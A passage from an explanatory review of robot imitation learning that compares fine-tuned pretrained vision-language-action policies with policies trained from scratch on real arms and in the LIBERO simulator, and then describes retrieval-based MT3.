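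The adapters changed 2.7 million weights, or 0.07% of the model, and covered only some of the attention layers in the action expert. The second method changed about 430 million weights. But the adapters' poor result was probably due more to the settings than to low-rank adaptation itself. In a pilot with 100 demonstrations, increasing the adapters' learning rate tenfold raised the score from 0 to 5 out of 10. Training them for at least twice as long at the original rate didn't help, though Cowling tested that in only ten attempts.

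Ferchau and colleagues had found nearly the opposite with $\pi_0$, the predecessor of $\pi_{0.5}$. Adapters worked, and training only the action expert failed. But their adapter method also updated the language and vision parts of the model and ran for 60,000 steps, ten times as many as Cowling's. A method that works for one model on one arm can fail on another, and only a test on the robot shows whether it works.

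### Two seconds of standing still

Diffusion Policy also failed almost completely at first. In 106 of 110 attempts, the arm never started. The recordings begin with a median pause of 2.8 seconds before the operator moves, and Cowling suspected that the policy was imitating this pause. After Cowling cut it from every recording, policies trained the same way started in 135 of 150 attempts (90%, up from 4%). A control policy that Cowling later trained on the untrimmed recordings failed to start in nine of ten attempts, so the robot itself probably hadn't changed.

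The length of the action chunk may partly explain the freezing. Diffusion Policy predicts 1.6 seconds of movement at a time, which is shorter than the pause at the start of most recordings, so the correct prediction for the first frames is to stay still for the whole chunk. The arm stays still, the camera image doesn't change, and the policy makes the same prediction again. ACT predicts 3.3 seconds, so its first chunk usually includes the start of the movement. But $\pi_{0.5}$ predicts only 1.7 seconds and never froze with either fine-tuning method, even though it was trained on the same untrimmed recordings.

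SmolVLA, which also predicts 1.7 seconds ahead, never started in 94 of 200 attempts. When it did start, it succeeded in 66% of attempts with 50 demonstrations, 61% with 100 and 71% with 200, so the drop in its overall success after 50 demonstrations comes mostly from freezing. Cowling did not retrain it on the trimmed recordings.

Either fault alone could have distorted the study's conclusion about pretraining. The adapter settings would have reversed the ranking, and the pause would have exaggerated the pretrained policy's lead. The table compares $\pi_{0.5}$ with Diffusion Policy at 50 demonstrations, as a team might have if it had tried only one version of each.

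| | Diffusion Policy, pause left in (0 of 20) | Diffusion Policy, pause cut (25 of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, adapters (1 of 30) | pretrained ahead by 3 points | from scratch ahead by 47 points |
| $\pi_{0.5}$, action expert (27 of 40) | pretrained ahead by 68 points | pretrained ahead by 18 points |

Both policies work only in the bottom right cell. The team would have concluded from the other three cells that neither approach works, that pretraining is harmful, or that training from scratch is hopeless.

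Fixing problems for only some policies can also distort a comparison. Cowling fixed the recordings for Diffusion Policy and the fine-tuning method for $\pi_{0.5}$, but left SmolVLA's freezing alone and ran ACT with default settings. These uneven fixes probably understate SmolVLA's performance. They may also slightly overstate $\pi_{0.5}$'s, since Cowling chose its fine-tuning method after testing several on the robot, but hardly by enough to explain its 43-point lead at 25 demonstrations.

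### Other tests on the same kind of arm

Three other 2026 studies compared ACT with a large pretrained policy on SO-101 arms, and the results favoured pretraining in all three. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (Yu and Qiu, 2026) used four tasks, including packing snacks in a box. *Imitation Learning for Robot Assistance in Open Surgery* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) trained the arm to grasp a surgeon's trailing thread. The table shows average success rates.

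| Study | Demonstrations per task | Tasks | Attempts per policy and task | ACT | Large pretrained policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ArmnetBench v0.1* | 50 | 12 | about 30 | 19% | 48% ($\pi_{0.5}$) |
| Cowling | 50 | 1 | 40 | 45% | 68% ($\pi_{0.5}$) |
| Yu and Qiu | 100 | 4 | 20 | 34% | 56% ($\pi_{0.5}$) |
| Cowling | 100 | 1 | 40 | 93% | 75% ($\pi_{0.5}$) |
| Wang and colleagues | 160 | 1 | 20 | 50% | 75% ($\pi_0$) |
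| Cowling | 200 | 1 | 40 | 88% | 73% ($\pi_{0.5}$) |

So 78 demonstrations is not a general threshold. Differences between tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. In *ArmnetBench v0.1*, the closest match to Cowling's task is putting a carton of eye drops in a basket. With 50 demonstrations, ACT and $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded about equally often (63% and 67%). When the same carton had to go on a shelf, ACT never succeeded and $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded 70% of the time. A policy trained from scratch beat $\pi_{0.5}$ on three of the 12 tasks. On one of these, opening a lamp's door with two arms, Diffusion Policy succeeded 73% of the time and $\pi_{0.5}$ 23%.

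Pretraining seems to help more on longer tasks, as it did at Toyota. Yu and Qiu gave each model 100 demonstrations per task. ACT moved a pen across the table in 75% of attempts and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 95%, but ACT packed all the snacks in 10% and $\pi_{0.5}$ in 55%. $\pi_{0.5}$ also recovered from 31% of its mistakes, such as failed grasps, compared with 6% for ACT.

Wang and colleagues also tested the policies in changed surroundings by removing the blue surgical drape from around the work area, which exposed the clutter of the laboratory. ACT's success rate fell from 50% to 10%, Diffusion Policy's from 65% to 10%, and $\pi_0$'s from 75% to 50%. Cowling's ten arrangements all lay within the area that the demonstrations covered, with the same table and objects, so apart from the dimmer light, Cowling did not test how well a policy copes with change.

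The surgical study also gives some support to the idea that Cowling's $\pi_{0.5}$ was trained too briefly. Its $\pi_0$ was trained on each frame about ten times, compared with two to four times for Cowling's $\pi_{0.5}$ on the two largest sets. But the tasks are too different to show whether the longer training matters, and the 25-point gap between $\pi_0$ and ACT is a difference of five attempts out of 20 per policy.

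### A thesis and a mining test

Getting a fine-tuned policy to work can take a lot of effort. In a University of Tartu master's thesis, *Adaptation and Generalisation of a Vision-Language-Action Model on a New Embodiment*, Skrodelis (2026) fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ to pick up and place objects with a UR5e, an industrial arm, using up to 50 demonstrations. The pretraining data of $\pi_0$ had included that type of arm, but $\pi_{0.5}$ didn't work without fine-tuning. Skrodelis got a working policy only after training 87 checkpoints, or saved versions of the weights, while changing the configuration and the data. According to the thesis's Estonian summary, results were already at their best with 10 demonstrations.

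The final policy completed an average of 80% of the task's steps in familiar conditions. Across 17 changed conditions, such as a moved camera, the average was 40%, and the robot never finished the task. Pretraining therefore did not make this policy robust to such changes. The thesis did not train a policy from scratch for comparison, so it is evidence of how much effort fine-tuning takes, not of which method works better. That effort also partly reflects the experience and setup of the one person who searched through the 87 versions. But *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (2026), by Siemens engineers, also describes adapting $\pi_{0.5}$ to a single packing job as iterative work.

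The second small study is about mining, where ore can block the pit above a crusher and clearing it by hand has killed workers. In *A Robotic Testbed for Autonomous Dump Pocket Cleaning Using Imitation Learning*, Meza Pinedo and Pajares Correa built a tabletop version of the task, using three kilograms of cat litter as the ore and a scoop on an SO-ARM100, an arm closely related to the SO-101. They recorded 162 demonstrations and trained each policy on 129 of them. In ten minutes of digging, $\pi_{0.5}$ removed 404 grams, ACT 169, SmolVLA 113 and Diffusion Policy 57. A person working at the rate of the demonstrations would have removed about 620 grams.

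Each policy had only one session, so we can't estimate how much these numbers would vary by chance. The expert moved about 16 grams per scoop, so ACT's lead over SmolVLA equals three or four expert scoops. ACT would take more than three minutes to move that much. All the policies except $\pi_{0.5}$ hesitated at the start. Meza Pinedo and Pajares Correa attribute this to the scene looking much the same at the beginning and end of a recording. They suggest that the written instruction helped $\pi_{0.5}$, but SmolVLA received the same instruction and still hesitated.

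$\pi_{0.5}$'s lead over ACT, about 15 scoops, is harder to dismiss. It conflicts with Cowling's result at 100 demonstrations, though differences in training may partly explain this. Meza Pinedo and Pajares Correa used the version of each policy that best predicted held-out recordings, which for ACT came after 9,205 training steps, while Cowling trained ACT for 100,000. Prediction accuracy was a poor guide to performance in the Quake experiments, so ACT may have been trained for too few steps in the mining test.

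### Costs and practical advice

Cowling ran all the policies on one consumer graphics card with 16 GB of memory. Each policy paused briefly to compute the next chunk, but none fell far below the target of 30 commands a second.

| Policy | Training time per run | Training processor | Pause before each new chunk |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 4.6 hours | A10G | 0.01 s |
| Diffusion Policy | 13.4 hours | A10G | 0.04 s |
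| SmolVLA | 2.7 hours | A100 | 0.08 s |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 10.6 hours | A100 | 0.17 s |

Cowling advises fine-tuning a pretrained policy with fewer than about 50 demonstrations, and training ACT as a baseline with 100 or more before assuming that the task needs a larger model. The advice to fine-tune holds for $\pi_{0.5}$ but not for pretrained policies in general. SmolVLA was no better than ACT with 12 demonstrations and did worse with 25, though its frozen weights contributed. The advice to train ACT first is sound even for tasks on which ACT would do worse, because training it takes little compute.

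A third option is to record more demonstrations. If resetting the balls takes 20 seconds, as it did during testing, going from 25 to 100 demonstrations takes about 46 minutes. In Cowling's test, that increase raised ACT's success rate from 28% to 93%, well above what $\pi_{0.5}$ reached with any number of demonstrations. ACT also trained in less than half the time, on a slower processor. Pretraining saves little work on a ten-second tabletop task, but it saves more when each demonstration needs a surgeon or takes several minutes.

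Cowling also recommends training the action expert instead of adapters unless someone has tuned the adapters. This fits the data from this arm but not the data from Ferchau and colleagues. The advice to cut idle frames from the start of recordings has better support, at least for Diffusion Policy. ACT never froze, but it also started later with more demonstrations, after a median of 0.6 seconds with 12 and 1.3 seconds with 200.

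The last piece of advice is to compare two policies on more than ten attempts each unless the expected difference is very large. Cowling made 12 pairs of runs, each testing the same trained policy twice on the same ten arrangements. The two scores in a pair differed by an average of two successes, and a third of the individual arrangements changed from success to failure or the reverse. By Cowling's calculation, two policies have to differ by about six successes out of ten before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. Scoring mistakes were a smaller source of error. Cowling checked the operator's score sheet against the recordings and found that 27 of 1,340 entries were wrong. Correcting them reduced the total number of successes from 473 to 463.

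## Simulated robot tasks: how the pretrained model changes the number of demonstrations needed

On Cowling's arm, fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ did far better than fine-tuned SmolVLA with 25 demonstrations or fewer, so whether fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on the pretrained policy. Comparing many policies on real robots would take months of resetting scenes, which a simulator does automatically. Chand and Villa Floran (2026), in *How Many Demonstrations Does a VLA Need?*, fine-tuned six VLAs on LIBERO, the simulated benchmark used in the OpenVLA tests. They did 120 training runs and more than 550,000 simulated attempts.

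Two of the models, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$, come from the company Physical Intelligence. The other four are successive versions of GR00T, NVIDIA's family of VLAs for humanoid robots: N1, N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7. Each run started from the publicly released weights and used behavioural cloning.

### Fifty demonstrations for ten tasks

LIBERO has four suites of ten tasks each. Tasks in the Spatial suite differ in how the objects are laid out, those in the Object suite differ in which object the robot has to move, and those in the Goal suite differ in what the robot has to do. The Long suite has longer tasks that chain several steps. Each suite comes with 379 to 454 demonstrations.

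Chand and Villa Floran count demonstrations per LIBERO suite, so a budget of 50 means about five per task, and a budget of 5 leaves at least half of the tasks without any. Cowling counts them per task, so 50 demonstrations in LIBERO is a much smaller budget than 50 on Cowling's arm.

They tested each saved version of a policy in 400 attempts, 40 per task, and reported the best version's success rate:

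| Model | Spatial, 25 | Spatial, 50 | Spatial, all 432 | Long, 50 | Long, 100 | Long, all 379 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 35.8% | 63.0% | 97.7% | 14.5% | 49.8% | 85.0% |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 75.0% | 94.2% | 97.2% | 66.5% | 86.8% | 98.0% |
| GR00T N1 | – | – | 84.2% | – | – | 68.7% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 44.8% | 73.0% | 98.8% | 24.5% | 50.0% | 89.0% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 4.5% | 30.8% | 97.2% | 28.0% | 56.0% | 88.4% |
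| GR00T N1.7 | 27.5% | 60.5% | 97.2% | 30.0% | 52.0% | 89.8% |

With all the Spatial data, five of the six models score between 97% and 99%, but with 50 demonstrations the same five range from 31% to 94%. The gap is even larger on the Long tasks, where $\pi_{0.5}$ reaches 63.5% with 25 demonstrations, more than any other model reaches with 100.

With 400 attempts, the standard error of each score is at most 2.5 points, so most of these gaps are far too large to be explained by chance in testing. Chance in training is harder to rule out because there was only one run per setting. On the Goal suite, $\pi_0$ scored 22.0% with 15 demonstrations and 21.5% with 25, which suggests that chance can cancel the benefit of ten more demonstrations. Choosing the best saved version by its test score also inflates the results slightly.

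### The data-efficiency multiplier

To summarise the differences in one number, Chand and Villa Floran take a reference model trained on $B$ demonstrations and look for $B'$, the smallest tested budget at which another model does at least as well:

$$\text{multiplier} = \frac{B}{B'}$$

On the Object suite, $\pi_0$ scored 44.5% with 50 demonstrations. $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 41.8% with 10 and 61.5% with 15, so it needed 15 to match $\pi_0$ ($B' = 15$), and the multiplier is $50/15 \approx 3.3$. Across the four suites, the multiplier between these two models ranged from 2 to 5.

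The multiplier is usually too low because it can only use tested budgets. In the Object example, linear interpolation puts the crossing at about 10.7 demonstrations, for a multiplier of 4.7. On Long, $\pi_0$ scored 14.5% with 50 demonstrations and $\pi_{0.5}$ scored 63.5% with 25, yet the multiplier is only 2 because 25 was the smallest budget tested. A large multiplier can also mean very little if the weaker policy rarely succeeds. On Spatial, $\pi_{0.5}$ gets a multiplier of 5 over N1.6 with 25 demonstrations, but N1.6 succeeded in only 4.5% of attempts at that budget.

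$\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ have the same design, a vision-language model called PaliGemma joined to an action expert. Physical Intelligence mainly changed the pretraining, adding web data, more varied robot data and examples of breaking a task into subtasks, so the pretraining is the most likely source of $\pi_{0.5}$'s lead.

### Newer versions that adapt worse

More pretraining didn't always help. NVIDIA pretrained N1.6 on several thousand more hours of robot recordings than N1.5, and NVIDIA (2026) describes pretraining N1.7 on 20,854 hours of first-person video of people working. NVIDIA reports that each version performs better than the one before it. But N1.5 beat both newer models on Spatial, Object and Goal at every number of demonstrations tested. On Object, it scored 46.5% with 25 demonstrations, while N1.6 scored 40.2% with 50. The newer models were slightly ahead only on Long. As with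 VPT in Minecraft, how well a model performed before fine-tuning was a poor guide to how well it could be adapted.

The comparison may be unfair to N1.6, though. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.6* (2025) explains that the model predicts movements relative to the robot's current position, and that such movements tend to accumulate errors when the dataset is small. NVIDIA also found that N1.6 needs more careful tuning than N1.5 to prevent overfitting, and used extra data augmentation and mixed in pretraining data to control it. Chand and Villa Floran gave all the GR00T models the same settings, which is a sensible way to compare them but may not get the best performance from each.

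### Training steps as a second cost

The number of training steps a model needs is a separate cost from the number of demonstrations. Every step in the study processed 48 examples, so the counts are comparable between models. The table shows how many steps each model took to reach 80% success with all the demonstrations:

| Model | Spatial | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 2,000 | 3,000 | 16,900 |
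| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 400 | 800 | 2,600 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 2,000 | 2,700 | 7,800 |
| GR00T N1.6 | 3,800 | 3,300 | 7,800 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 3,000 | 2,700 | 9,600 |

On Spatial, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ perform equally well in the end, but $\pi_0$ takes five times as many steps to reach 80%. In practice, the smaller number of steps for $\pi_{0.5}$ saves little time. *Finetuning Vision-Language-Action Models Requires Fewer Layers Than You Think* (2026) reports that fine-tuning GR00T N1.5 for 24,000 steps took 2.8 hours, or about 8,500 steps an hour. At that speed, even $\pi_0$'s 16,900 steps on Long would take about two hours. This is only a rough conversion because the batch sizes and models differ.

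Chand and Villa Floran trained for six to eight passes over the available demonstrations, so a smaller demonstration budget also meant fewer training steps. One pass takes about 1,070 steps with all 432 Spatial demonstrations but only about 60 with 25, and at that budget the GR00T models stopped after roughly 400 steps. N1.6 needed 2,600 steps to reach 70% even with all the data, so its 4.5% may be due more to the short training than to the number of demonstrations. NVIDIA's own fine-tuning runs on small datasets typically lasted 10,000 to 30,000 steps. Longer runs on the small budgets might have narrowed the gaps between models, though they could also have caused overfitting.

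### Freezing the vision-language part

Training only a VLA's action part, and freezing the vision-language part that processes the images and the instruction, takes less memory. Chand and Villa Floran tried this on two suites, using all the demonstrations:

| Model | Weights still training | Spatial, all weights | Spatial, frozen | Long, all weights | Long, frozen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_0$ | 0.58 billion | 97.7% | 74.8% | 85.0% | 29.5% |
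| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 0.69 billion | 97.2% | 74.0% | 98.0% | 47.2% |
| GR00T N1 | – | 84.2% | 76.5% | 68.7% | 57.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 1.07 billion | 98.8% | 97.0% | 89.0% | 83.5% |
| GR00T N1.6 | 1.42 billion | 97.2% | 92.8% | 88.4% | 89.0% |
| GR00T N1.7 | 1.62 billion | 97.2% | 96.8% | 89.8% | 91.0% |

Freezing lowered the $\pi$ models' scores by 23 to 56 points, but lowered those of GR00T N1.5, N1.6 and N1.7 by at most 6. The drop was even larger with few demonstrations. With 50 demonstrations on Long, $\pi_{0.5}$ fell from 66.5% to 4.8%.

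Chand and Villa Floran suggest that pretraining explains this. NVIDIA kept GR00T's vision-language part largely frozen during pretraining, so the action part learned to work with mostly fixed features and can do the same during fine-tuning. Physical Intelligence trained both parts of the $\pi$ models, so each part adjusted to the other, and adapting these models to a new task may require changing both.

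The models' histories only partly fit this explanation. NVIDIA's *GR00T N1.5* (2025) lists a fully frozen vision-language part as a change from N1, and N1 lost more from freezing (8 and 12 points) than its successors did. But NVIDIA trained the top four layers of N1.6's vision-language part, and N1.6 still lost only 4 points on Spatial and nothing on Long. Physical Intelligence trained $\pi_{0.5}$ with "knowledge insulation", according to its *openpi*, the collection of models and code from which the $\pi$ weights came. This technique stops the action part's errors from changing the vision-language part, which learns about actions through a separate prediction task. The two parts of $\pi_{0.5}$ therefore didn't adjust to each other in the simple way the explanation assumes, yet freezing hurt $\pi_{0.5}$ about as much as $\pi_0$.

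The evidence is also correlational. The six models fall into two families that differ in data, design and learning rates as well as in how their developers pretrained them. GR00T's action part is about twice the size of the one in the $\pi$ models, so it may be better able to compensate for a frozen vision-language part. A proper test would pretrain the same model twice, changing only whether the vision-language part is frozen. Few groups could afford this, since NVIDIA used 1,000 H100 processors to pretrain N1.5.

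Whatever the cause, someone with limited memory can train only the action part of a recent GR00T model, but should avoid doing so with $\pi_0$ or $\pi_{0.5}$. Ferchau and colleagues' assembly tests with $\pi_0$ support this. Low-rank adapters in the action part alone fell short in *VLAFlow* and did worst on the Long suite, at 49% with 26 million trainable weights. Cowling trained only the action expert of $\pi_{0.5}$, which may be one reason the model's success rate stopped rising after 25 demonstrations.

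### Two comparisons with training from scratch

Every run in the six-model study started from a pretrained VLA, so the study can't show how much pretraining reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Chen, Pacaud and Schmid (2026) tested the effect of pretraining in *Hi3R-VLA*. Their policy combines camera images with depth measurements to build a 3D model of the scene, and has fewer than 250 million trainable weights. They pretrained one version on 35,238 demonstrations (187 hours) from DROID, a public collection of recordings from real one-armed robots, and left out this step for another. They then trained both on 24 simulated kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark.

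With 5 demonstrations per task, pretraining on DROID raised the success rate by 18.6 points, from about 36% to 54.3%. With 50 per task, the gain was 6.5 points, from 72.3% to 78.8%. The version without DROID needed 10 demonstrations per task to reach 50.8%, so pretraining on DROID at least halved the number of demonstrations needed to reach that rate. One policy learned all 24 tasks, so the smallest training set contained 120 demonstrations.

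This test avoids the weak baseline used in several other comparisons. With 50 demonstrations per task, Chen and colleagues trained the version without DROID for about twice as many steps as the pretrained one. That version still wasn't trained entirely from scratch, because both versions used pretrained image, text and 3D encoders. Starting the 3D encoder from random weights as well lowered success by only 0.4 points, from 72.3% to 71.9%. The gain came mostly from the robot recordings, as it did with OpenVLA.

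Pretraining also took little compute by the standards of this field. It ran for about 79,000 steps on four H100 processors. If each step took under a second, as Chen and colleagues report for fine-tuning, that is less than 90 processor-hours. VPT took over 155,000 processor-hours, though on older processors.

Tharwat, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Action Pretraining Through World Modeling*, pretrained a policy without any robot data. They used about 22,000 short clips of people handling everyday objects. The clips include no recorded actions, so the team had the policy invent its own:

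1. The policy receives a frame and an instruction and outputs a sequence of "latent actions", each a list of seven numbers with no fixed meaning.
2. A world model receives the frame and these numbers and predicts the next $n$ frames.
3. Training adjusts both networks to make the predicted frames $\hat x$ match the real ones $x$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\lVert x_{t+k}-\hat x_{t+k}\rVert^2 + \beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}$$

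The second term keeps the world model's predictions close to what it infers from the real frames. To predict a hand pushing a cup to the left, the world model needs numbers that distinguish pushing left from pushing right, so the policy learns to output numbers that work like an action. The team then discards the world model and fine-tunes the policy on robot demonstrations by behavioural cloning.

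Unlike VPT, this method doesn't need a network trained on recorded key presses to label its videos. On LIBERO's Long suite, a Diffusion Policy pretrained this way succeeded 77.0% of the time with 20 demonstrations per task, while the same policy trained from scratch reached 70.5% with 50. So pretraining on human video replaced more than 30 of the 50 demonstrations. Tharwat and colleagues trained the from-scratch version only on 50, so the experiment doesn't show whether the gap is larger with fewer demonstrations, as it was for Chen and colleagues.

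The from-scratch result also depends heavily on the policy design. Tharwat and colleagues tested BAKU too, a small transformer policy with about 7 million weights. Trained from scratch, it scored 89.0% on Long, and pretraining raised this to only 91.0%. The table puts these results next to those of the six-model study, with budgets converted to demonstrations per task:

| Policy on LIBERO's Long suite | About 5 per task | 10 | 20 | All (38 to 50) |
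|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\pi_{0.5}$, fine-tuned | 66.5% | 86.8% | – | 98.0% |
| $\pi_0$, fine-tuned | 14.5% | 49.8% | – | 85.0% |
| GR00T N1.7, fine-tuned | 30.0% | 52.0% | – | 89.8% |
| Diffusion Policy, pretrained on human video | 46.0% | – | 77.0% | 88.0% |
| Diffusion Policy, from scratch | – | – | – | 70.5% |
| BAKU, from scratch | – | – | – | 89.0% |

With all the data, BAKU from scratch did better than $\pi_0$ and about as well as GR00T N1.7, which has several hundred times as many weights. Only $\pi_{0.5}$ did clearly better. With five demonstrations per task, the small policy pretrained on human video beat both $\pi_0$ and N1.7. One likely reason is that Tharwat and colleagues trained for 105 passes over the demonstrations, while Chand and Villa Floran trained for six to eight, which supports the suspicion that the larger models were stopped too early when demonstrations were few.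 The two studies also differ in other ways, so differences of a few points between their rows mean little.

Pretrained VLAs beat policies trained from scratch on DexSuite, a set of simulated tasks with grippers and robot hands. Chen and colleagues report 50.4% for ACT and 43.8% for Diffusion Policy, each trained on a single task with 50 demonstrations, against 64.0% for $\pi_{0.5}$ and 69.4% for $\pi_0$. So $\pi_{0.5}$ doesn't always adapt better than $\pi_0$. On the kitchen tasks, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached 52.9% with 50 demonstrations per task, below the 72.3% that Chen and colleagues' policy reached without robot pretraining. That policy used depth measurements, which are error-free in a simulator but not from a real camera.

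### How far the simulator results carry over

LIBERO tests a policy under conditions very close to its demonstrations. According to *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties*, the target object has the same position in all 50 standard starting arrangements in six of the ten Object tasks, and it always starts within 5 mm of its position in the demonstrations. A policy can score well by learning those positions.

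To see how much this matters, the researchers moved the target by 4 to 12 cm and kept only the new positions where a separate model usually succeeded. X-VLA and $\pi_{0.5}$, two VLAs that both scored about 98% on the standard arrangements, scored 22.1% and 89.5% respectively at the new positions. Fine-tuning can also lower success at moved positions without lowering the standard score. When the researchers fine-tuned $\pi_{0.5}$ further on scripted demonstrations of one task, its standard score stayed at 100%, but its success at the moved positions fell from 93.3% to 34.7%. Fine-tuning on LIBERO's own human demonstrations lowered success at moved positions by only 6.6 points on average.

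LIBERO results therefore probably understate the benefit of pretraining when the environment changes. In Chen and colleagues' tests on a simulated two-armed robot, pretraining on DROID added 3.9 points in the scenes used for the demonstrations and 17.1 points when the lighting, background, table height and clutter varied. Toyota's team found the same pattern.

Test settings can also change how far one model leads another. In LIBERO, $\pi_0$ and $\pi_{0.5}$ by default carry out 50 predicted actions before taking a new observation. Reducing this to 10 raised $\pi_0$'s score on the Object suite from 70.5% to 87.3% and $\pi_{0.5}$'s from 85.7% to 98.2%. At the moved positions, the same change widened $\pi_{0.5}$'s lead over $\pi_0$ from 32 points to 77.

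Testing at moved positions doesn't necessarily predict real performance better than standard testing does. In SimplerEnv, a simulator built to imitate particular real robots, rankings from the two kinds of test agreed equally well with real-robot rankings. Simulation can even reverse a result, as it did on Toyota's kiwi task.

These studies include little real-robot evidence. Tharwat and colleagues pretrained BAKU on human video and fine-tuned it on 50 demonstrations of each of five tasks with a real arm. The pretrained model succeeded in 47 of 50 attempts, compared with 42 of 50 without pretraining. This difference could easily be due to chance. Chand and Villa Floran are still running their real-robot tests.

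The number of demonstrations needed is the simulated result least likely to carry over to a real robot. In the simulator, $\pi_{0.5}$ reached 63.5% on ten long tasks with an average of 2.5 demonstrations each, while on Cowling's real arm it reached 40% on one short task with 12. The simulated objects start almost where they did in the recordings, whereas Cowling's ball could be anywhere in the area the demonstrations covered.

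## Teaching a robot a thousand tasks by retrieval

Fine-tuning a large robot policy takes a new training run for each new set of tasks, even when the model needs only a few demonstrations. A robot can avoid that training by storing one recording of a task, moving its hand to where the recorded motion began, and playing the motion back. In *Learning a Thousand Tasks in a Day*, Dreczkowski, Vitiello and colleagues (2025) at Imperial College London taught a robot arm 1,000 everyday tasks this way, with one demonstration of each.

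The study compared its retrieval method, Multi-Task Trajectory Transfer (MT3), with several behavioural cloning policies, all trained only on the study's own demonstrations. It can therefore show that retrieval beats training from scratch on a few demonstrations, but it has no result on fine-tuning a pretrained policy. Two studies in simulation from November 2026 fill part of that gap.

### Moving into position, then interacting

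MT3 splits a manipulation into two phases, alignment and interaction. When someone plugs in a lamp, alignment brings the plug in front of the socket's holes, and the hand can take almost any path to get there. Interaction is pushing the plug in, where the exact motion matters. A conventional cloned policy has to learn both phases as one continuous movement.

In both phases, MT3 uses a stored demonstration instead of a network that predicts actions. It searches its library once, before the arm moves, whereas VINN and the Minecraft retrieval agent keep searching while they act.

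Di Palo and Johns (2023), in *On the Effectiveness of Retrieval, Alignment, and Replay in Manipulation*, introduced this combination in the same laboratory. An operator placed the robot's hand near an object, and the robot moved on its own to random positions above it, taking a picture from each with a camera on its wrist. Since its distance from the operator's starting position was known for each picture, the pictures could train an alignment network without further human work. The operator then demonstrated the interaction once, which took less than a minute.

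Given a new object, the program found the most similar stored picture, lined up the hand as it had been for the pictured object, and replayed the motion. After one demonstration for each of ten objects, the robot succeeded in 80% of attempts with those objects, 73% with new objects of the same kinds and 67% with new kinds of object. For instance, it picked up a banana by copying the grasp for a bottle lying on its side.

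Di Palo and Johns also tested whether replaying one recording is as good as cloning the interaction. They used the same alignment network for both and tested each task on an unfamiliar object of the same kind:

| Task | Replay, 1 demonstration | Cloned, 1 demonstration | Cloned, 10 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a can | 80% | 30% | 70% |
| Grasp a mug | 70% | 30% | 80% |
| Unscrew a bottle | 50% | 0% | 10% |
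| Pour | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Close a bottle | 80% | 20% | 60% |
| Insert bread in a toaster | 70% | 10% | 70% |
| Average | 73% | 23% | 62% |

Replaying one demonstration did far better than cloning one, but its lead over cloning ten is much less certain. Most of that lead comes from unscrewing the bottle. Without that task, replay averages 78% and cloning from ten demonstrations averages 72%. If each score comes from ten attempts, as in the study's other tests, the overall 11-point lead could easily be chance.

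### Putting toast in a toaster

MT3 replaces the learned alignment network with a geometric calculation, and it adds written instructions so that the robot can tell many tasks apart. Suppose the robot already holds a slice of toast. For the demonstration, a person moves the hand until the toast hovers over the slot, starts recording, and pushes the toast in. The program stores the hand's motion, a depth image of the scene and the text "insert toast into toaster". Later, with the toaster somewhere else on the table, MT3 works as follows:

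1. **Find the toaster.** A camera on the robot's head takes a colour image with depth. A pretrained network finds the object that the instruction names, and the program turns its visible surface into a point cloud, a set of points in 3D.
2. **Choose a demonstration.** The program keeps the demonstrations whose text describes the same skill. A small pretrained network then summarises the shape and position of each toaster as a list of numbers, and the program picks the demonstration whose list is most similar to that of the present toaster.
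3. **Compare the two toasters.** A pretrained pose estimator works out the shift and rotation, $T_\delta$, that would carry the recorded toaster to the place of the present one. A standard method for fitting point clouds together then refines the estimate.
4. **Move the hand.** The program applies the same shift and rotation to the hand's recorded starting pose, and a motion planner takes the hand there:

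$$T^{\text{test}}_{\text{hand}} = T_\delta \, T^{\text{demo}}_{\text{hand}}$$

5. **Replay the motion.** The robot repeats the recorded velocities, measured relative to the hand.

The hand's starting pose stays fixed relative to the toaster. If the toaster has turned by 30°, the starting pose turns by 30° too, and so does the push into the slot, because the velocities are relative to the hand. The program handles an unfamiliar toaster as if it were the recorded one.

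This leaves little room for error in the third step. If the estimated angle is 2° off, a slot 10 cm from the toaster's centre is about 3.5 mm from its estimated position. That error is harmless when wiping a plate but can make inserting a plug fail.

MT3 needs no training on the new task, but it relies on networks pretrained on other data to find the object, summarise its shape and estimate its pose. These networks are not policies, because they don't output actions.

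### The cloned policies

Dreczkowski and colleagues compared all four combinations of cloning and retrieval with a single cloned policy for the whole movement:

| Method | Alignment | Interaction |
|---|---|---|
| MT-ACT+ | one cloned policy for both phases | one cloned policy for both phases |
| BC-BC | cloned | cloned |
| BC-Ret | cloned | replayed |
| Ret-BC | pose estimation and planning | cloned |
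| MT3 | pose estimation and planning | replayed |

All the cloned policies use the same network design, adapted from MT-ACT, which extends ACT to many tasks. The network receives the object's point cloud and the instruction and predicts a chunk of three movements. The only parts the paper describes as pretrained are the networks that locate the object and the one that encodes the instruction.

The baselines had more help than most policies trained from scratch. Because the recordings begin with the hand already in position, the team simulated 1,000 straight-line approaches for each demonstration to train the cloned alignment policies and MT-ACT+. They also added noise to the training data and chose the network's size separately for each amount of data.

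But training from scratch is a weak baseline with so few demonstrations, as ACT's results on Cowling's arm showed. Beating MT-ACT+ in this range therefore doesn't imply beating a fine-tuned policy.

### From one to 50 demonstrations per task

The controlled experiments took 3,450 attempts on a real robot. In one experiment, the team varied the number of demonstrations per task from 1 to 50 across 12 tasks, which involved boxes, pans, toasters and backpacks. They tested each method on these tasks and on eight more with unfamiliar objects, three times per task. The object could be anywhere in an 80 by 45 cm area, at any angle.

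MT3 performed best at every number of demonstrations tested. With three per task, it did better than any other method did with 50. The team describes the split methods as an order of magnitude more data-efficient than the single cloned policy with fewer than ten demonstrations. They show the success rates only in graphs, without exact numbers.
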